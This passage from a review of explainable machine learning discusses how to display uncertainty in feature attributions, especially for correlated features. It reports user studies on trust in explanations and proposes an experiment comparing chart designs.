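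This is relevant to image classifiers, where every pixel has an attribution. Marx and colleagues put a second map next to the attributions of a handwritten digit, using darker colours for pixels with more uncertain attributions. Like separate error bars, such a map can't show whether one pixel's attribution rises when its neighbour's falls. Repeated attribution maps could show this, but Zhao and Berger tested only regions whose attributions rose and fell together. Two pixels whose attributions move in opposite directions may be harder to spot.

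None of these experiments used feature attributions. For attributions, the scatter plot already exists as importance clouds, and rank ranges exist as a statistical method, but the tests described earlier measured their statistical properties, not what readers understood. Cohen and colleagues illustrate their chart but do not report a user test. Repeated bar charts, animated draws, dotplots of the sum and a bar with an undetermined split are therefore best regarded as proposals for attributions, supported by experiments on simpler quantities.

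For a printed report, a reasonable choice is one bar for the sum with its interval, followed by a row of about six small charts that each show a different split of the sum. On a screen, the small charts can become an animation with a pause button. If there are more than a few features, the correlated ones should be next to each other, since Hullman and colleagues suspect that bars are harder to compare when another bar is between them.

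### Showing two definitions

Animations and dotplots based on draws can mislead when they include both marginal and conditional attributions, because readers treat frequency as probability. In the earlier model 2x₁ + x₃, the unused feature x₂ has a marginal importance of 0 and a conditional importance of 1.28. If an animation showed each value in half of its frames, x₂ would appear to have a 50% chance of being important, although no such probability exists.

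*MetaExplorer* points out that conventional uncertainty displays need a distribution or boundaries to draw, so they leave out uncertainty that nobody has quantified. Computing an attribution under two definitions gives two numbers, but, as explained earlier, they can't be used as the ends of an interval.

The separate, titled panels suggested earlier avoid both problems, as long as they share a scale and list the features in the same order. In the salary example, the formula for conditional attributions also assigns 0.5 to each feature, but the 95% intervals are ±0.10 instead of ±1.39 if we treat the correlation as known.

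| Panel title | Salary | Income | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the score change when we change this input alone? | 0.5 ± 1.39 | 0.5 ± 1.39 | 1.0 ± 0.20 |
| How much does this feature reveal about the score? | 0.5 ± 0.10 | 0.5 ± 0.10 | 1.0 ± 0.20 |

The bars are identical, so a reader who missed the titles would probably think the second panel was a more precise version of the first. If the panels include draws, a given draw should show the same fitted model in both. Readers can then see that a model with 1.71 for salary and −0.69 for income in the first panel has about 0.5 for each in the second.

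### What the caption must state

Readers often have to guess what an error bar means. Correll and Gleicher examined 46 visualization papers that displayed averages and found that 22 had unlabelled error bars. The labelled bars stood for at least six different things, including standard errors, standard deviations, the full range, and 80% and 95% confidence intervals.

The word "uncertainty" is ambiguous when applied to attributions. *FINCH* (2025) presents a tool for exploring how features interact and tests it with people who had a lot of experience in machine learning. Some were confused at first about what the displayed uncertainty referred to, and one thought it was the uncertainty of the model's prediction. A caption that says "bars show uncertainty" is therefore not enough, even for experts.

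An attribution chart's caption should state:

- which question the attributions answer, and the average prediction they are measured from
- whether they describe one deployed model or the relationship in the population
- which sources of uncertainty the intervals include, and which they leave out
- the level of the intervals, and whether it applies to each feature separately or to all of them together
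- which features are strongly correlated, with the estimate and interval for their sum

For the applicant above, the caption might read: "Each bar shows how much the score would differ from the average applicant's if we changed that input alone. Salary and income have a correlation of 0.99. Together they add 1.0 point (95% interval 0.8 to 1.2), but we can't tell from 100 rows of data how much comes from each. The small charts show six splits that fit the data. They describe the relationship in the population, which we assume is linear, not the lender's current model."

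A caption can't replace marks on the chart that show uncertainty. In their remaining experiment, with 48 participants, Correll and Gleicher described a possible outcome in text below a bar chart and asked whether the real result would be higher or lower. When the chart had error bars, people gave the answer that followed from the estimate in 92% of trials. When only the text gave the margin of error, they did so in 62% of trials and were more confident in their answers. An analyst who draws two plain bars of 0.5 and explains the trade-off only in the caption may mislead even people who read the caption.

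## What people do with uncertainty shown in an explanation

Readers can easily mistake an error bar on an attribution for the uncertainty in the prediction, but the two can differ greatly. In the salary and income example, 100 rows of data determine the sum of the two attributions to within 0.20 but each attribution only to within 1.39, so the predicted score is much more certain than its explanation. With 10,000 rows and uncorrelated features, by contrast, each attribution is known to within 0.02, but noise in the outcome still leaves a new applicant's actual score uncertain by about 2 points either way.

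Most user studies of uncertainty in explanations look at uncertainty in the prediction. A few look at uncertainty in the attributions, but no published study seems to have shown people attributions that are uncertain because the features are correlated.

Even experts can confuse the two kinds of uncertainty, as one of the five people who tested *FINCH* did. The tool plots the average prediction for cases similar to the one being explained, with a band around the curve showing the standard deviation of the predictions for those cases. The band therefore mostly describes how much the cases differ, and more data would not remove it. All five testers eventually understood this, but they had someone guiding them through the tool, which most readers of a chart don't. Five people are also too few to tell how common the mistake is.

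Some charts divide the prediction's uncertainty among the features, which makes confusion even more likely. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) describes a 71-year-old smoker for whom a model wrongly predicted lung cancer. Their method gave the prediction an uncertainty of 0.92 and assigned 0.48 of this to smoking. An oncologist commented that a yes-or-no answer about smoking was not enough and that the amount mattered. In their study with medical experts, such explanations raised confidence in correct predictions and lowered it in incorrect ones, compared with an uncertainty score alone.

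The method produces smoking's 0.48 by multiplying the feature's share of the attributions by how badly a neural network reconstructs its value from a compressed version of the data, so the number is not an error bar on smoking's attribution. Features that are nearly copies of each other are easy to reconstruct from one another, so they would tend to get low numbers even though the split of credit between them is very uncertain.

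### Attributions with noisy inputs

*Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) provides the most detailed evidence on uncertain attributions. It reports an interview study and an experiment that used the same task. Participants played quality inspectors at a winery. A system used five chemical measurements to predict each wine's score from 0 to 100. Participants then gave their own estimate and accepted the wine if they thought it deserved more than 50.

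The uncertainty in the attributions came only from the margins of error in two measurements, alcohol and vinegar taint, and not from correlation between features. A better alcohol meter would reduce this uncertainty. When features are correlated, as salary and income are, more accurate records would not settle how to split the credit between them.

The researchers compared a system without explanations and four versions of a LIME bar chart:

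- **Plain:** the bars alone.
- **Show:** each bar has a ± number next to it. To compute this number, the program draws many values within the measurement error and recalculates the attribution for each. An early version used violin plots, but many people in a pilot study struggled to read them.
- **Suppress:** the chart gives less credit to uncertain measurements and more to the others.
- **Both:** the chart shows the suppressed bars with their smaller ± numbers.

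To suppress an attribution, the program adds a penalty to LIME's regression:

λ × Σ (σⱼ wⱼ)²

where wⱼ is the coefficient of measurement j, σⱼ is the standard deviation of its error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For one wine, this cut alcohol's attribution from 2.5 to 1.3 and raised that of sulphites from 0.9 to 1.4.

The suppressed chart describes the model less accurately, because the model still depends on alcohol as much as before. Wang, Zhang and Lim acknowledge this and let participants switch back to the original bars. The method would be risky in an audit. If a lender's records of a protected characteristic contained many errors, suppression would shrink that characteristic's attribution even if the model relied on it heavily.

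### What the interviews found

The researchers interviewed 12 people from a university mailing list, who thought aloud while using three of the four charts. Most understood the ± numbers, and several said the numbers helped them see where the uncertainty in the total score came from. But they used them in very different ways. Two people took the low end of alcohol's range to be safe, while another took the high end and accepted a borderline wine. One woman expected low vinegar taint to improve the wine, but its attribution was −0.1 ± 1.0. She decided the true value could be positive and raised her score by 1.

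When features are nearly collinear, readers would have even more room to pick an attribution that fits what they already believe. Someone who believes salary matters most could pick 1.89, the top of its interval, and overlook that income's attribution would then have to be about −0.89.

Another participant became less certain about the total score after seeing the ± numbers, although the stated uncertainty of the total had not changed. A third noticed that the ± numbers did not add up to the total's uncertainty. The researchers explained that their squares add up, which is correct when the errors are independent. But for salary and income, that rule would give ±1.97 for the sum instead of the correct ±0.20.

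### What the experiment found

In the experiment, 131 online workers each used two of the five versions, with 15 wines per version. They rated their trust in the system, their confidence in their decisions and the system's helpfulness from −3 to 3, where 1 means "slightly agree" and 2 means "agree".

| Measure | Plain | Show | Suppress | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per wine | 15.3 | 18.3 | No clear difference from plain | No clear difference from plain |
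| Correct decisions out of 15 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 13.9 | 13.6 |
| Trust | 1.35 | No clear difference from plain | 1.92 | 1.87 |
| Confidence | 1.22 | No clear difference from plain | 1.74 | No clear difference from plain |
| Helpfulness | 1.86 | No clear difference from plain | 2.26 | 2.30 |

Showing the uncertainty slowed participants by three seconds per wine and had no measurable benefit. Suppressing it raised trust and helpfulness, and also improved decisions when the ± numbers were not shown. When they were shown, the scores of participants who tolerated uncertainty well differed from the system's by an average of 2.1 points, compared with 3.6 points for the others.

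These results are weak evidence for suppression because the system correctly placed every wine above or below 50. Anyone who copied it would have made all 15 decisions correctly, so any chart that made people follow the system more closely would have looked like an improvement. Wang, Zhang and Lim chose this design deliberately and expect suppression to cause misplaced trust when the system is wrong.

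Suppression can also change the total score. For the wine above, it raises the sum of the attributions from 2.3 to 2.6. Three interviewees raised their estimates when the suppressed score was further above 50, so the better decisions may have come partly from a more decisive score.

The ± numbers also had little chance to help in this experiment, because every version showed the uncertainty of the total score, which was what participants needed for their decision. Uncertainty about attributions is most useful for judging which measurement mattered most, and participants did not have to do that.

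BayesLIME's credible intervals, which cover the uncertainty from LIME's random sampling, have also been part of a user study. Slack and colleagues asked 31 people to help assess the quality of the explanations and concluded that the explanations accurately capture the importance of the most influential features. This finding concerns the attributions and doesn't show how people use the intervals.

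### Confidence scores and warnings

Uncertainty about the prediction seems to help people more directly. In *Why not both?* (2025), 112 people guessed whether someone earned more than $100,000 and could revise their guess after seeing a model's prediction. One group saw only the prediction. Another also saw the model's confidence, a third also saw how often the model correctly classified people in each income class, and the last saw all of this plus SHAP charts.

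The model was right 75% of the time on these cases. After revising their guesses, all three groups that saw its confidence were significantly more accurate than the model. The SHAP charts did not improve accuracy further, but they did improve understanding. When asked which feature mattered most for a particular person, 64% of those who had seen the charts answered correctly, compared with nobody in the other groups. But when participants and the model were both confident, the group with charts became slightly less accurate after seeing the model's advice, possibly because they relied on it too much.

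The SHAP bars had no error bars, and a confidence score can't replace them. A model can be 84% confident in a prediction even if many equally accurate models would yield different explanations for it, as in the census study by Laberge and colleagues.

Ranges in an explanation can also make people rely on a system more. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to be different for the model to give another answer. Participants relied on the AI more when they saw explanations with ranges than when they saw no explanation, while explanations with single values had no significant effect. The advantage disappeared when key features were hidden. The result is a reason to check whether intervals on attributions make people trust a system too much, although the ranges in this study are not error bars.

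A written warning may have little effect. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered study in which 418 people in the UK judged 15 AI predictions about skin lesions. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the most influential pixels. One group learned beforehand that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change both the prediction and the explanation. The other groups saw no examples, or examples of confident predictions, uncertain predictions or both.

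The researchers calculated how far people's ratings were from several measures of the AI's actual performance. On about half of these measures, the warned group differed significantly from the group without examples in its trust in individual predictions. But the warned group had also seen both kinds of example, so the fairest comparison is with the group that saw both kinds without a warning, and those two groups didn't differ significantly. The warning also covered both predictions and explanations, so the study couldn't have shown which of them people were reacting to.

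Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the instructions. The set of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well trust matched the AI's performance, compared with 3% for the instructions. Part of this is because the AI's performance differed between sets, so the match would vary even if everyone gave every prediction a trust rating of 70 out of 100. The set of cases accounted for only 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

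### Studies of redundant features

The closest work on correlated features is about whether people can detect them. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 as they used SHAP and another tool to find common problems in data and models, including a pair of redundant features.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) repeated this task with an algorithm instead of people. The algorithm received explanations for 1,000 rows and had to decide whether the dataset contained two correlated features. With SHAP, it was right 75% of the time when 10% of the rows had the correlated pair and almost always when 90% did. With LIME, it was right about 55% of the time, close to guessing. SHAP values can therefore contain evidence of redundant features, but a person who sees one bar chart has far less information than an algorithm with 1,000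 explanations.

### A proposed experiment

A test of displays for correlated attributions should include some questions that people ought to be sure about and some they ought to be unsure about. Otherwise, as in the wine experiment, participants can do well by trusting everything. A single chart of near-collinear features allows both kinds of question.

Suppose a chart shows an estimated attribution of 1 for salary and 0 for income. Participants state the probability that salary's true attribution is larger than income's, and the probability that the two true attributions sum to more than 0.8 points. The correct answers depend on the data behind the chart.

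| Data behind the chart | Standard error of each attribution | Salary's attribution is larger | Together they add more than 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.99 | 0.71 | 76% | 98% |
| No correlation, outcome seven times as noisy | 0.71 | 84% | 58% |
| No correlation | 0.10 | Over 99% | 92% |

To make these answers exact, the researchers would draw each chart's true pair of attributions from the joint distribution around the estimates. They could then pay participants according to how close their stated probabilities were to the truth, using a rule that rewards honest answers.

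The first two rows of the table produce identical charts if each feature has its own error bar. Someone who assumes the errors are independent will answer 84% for the order and 58% for the sum in both cases. For the correlated features, the first answer is 8 points too high and the second is 40 points too low.

Participants would be randomly assigned to one of four displays:

- plain bars
- bars with separate error bars
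- separate error bars and a sentence that gives the correlation and the interval for the sum
- one bar for the sum with its interval, and six small charts that each show a plausible split

Comparing the last two displays would show whether the small charts help more than a sentence with much the same information. If people's average errors have a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a difference of 5 points between two groups takes about 140 people per group, or 560 for all four groups.

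Overconfidence is how much people overstate the probability that salary's attribution is larger, and needless distrust is how much they understate the probability in the question about the sum. The researchers should report the two separately because averaging the errors can hide both. For the correlated features, someone who answers 90% to the first question and 84% to the second is 14 points too high and 14 points too low, so their average error is zero.

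Participants should also decide whether to accept the model's predicted score for each applicant. A quarter of the predictions could be clearly wrong, with the same error rate for the first and third kinds of data. If people reject more correct predictions when the features are correlated, they are probably mistaking uncertainty about the explanation for uncertainty about the prediction. To keep one judgement from influencing the next, the researchers could tell participants that each chart describes a different model, as *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) did in its study of trust in image classifiers.
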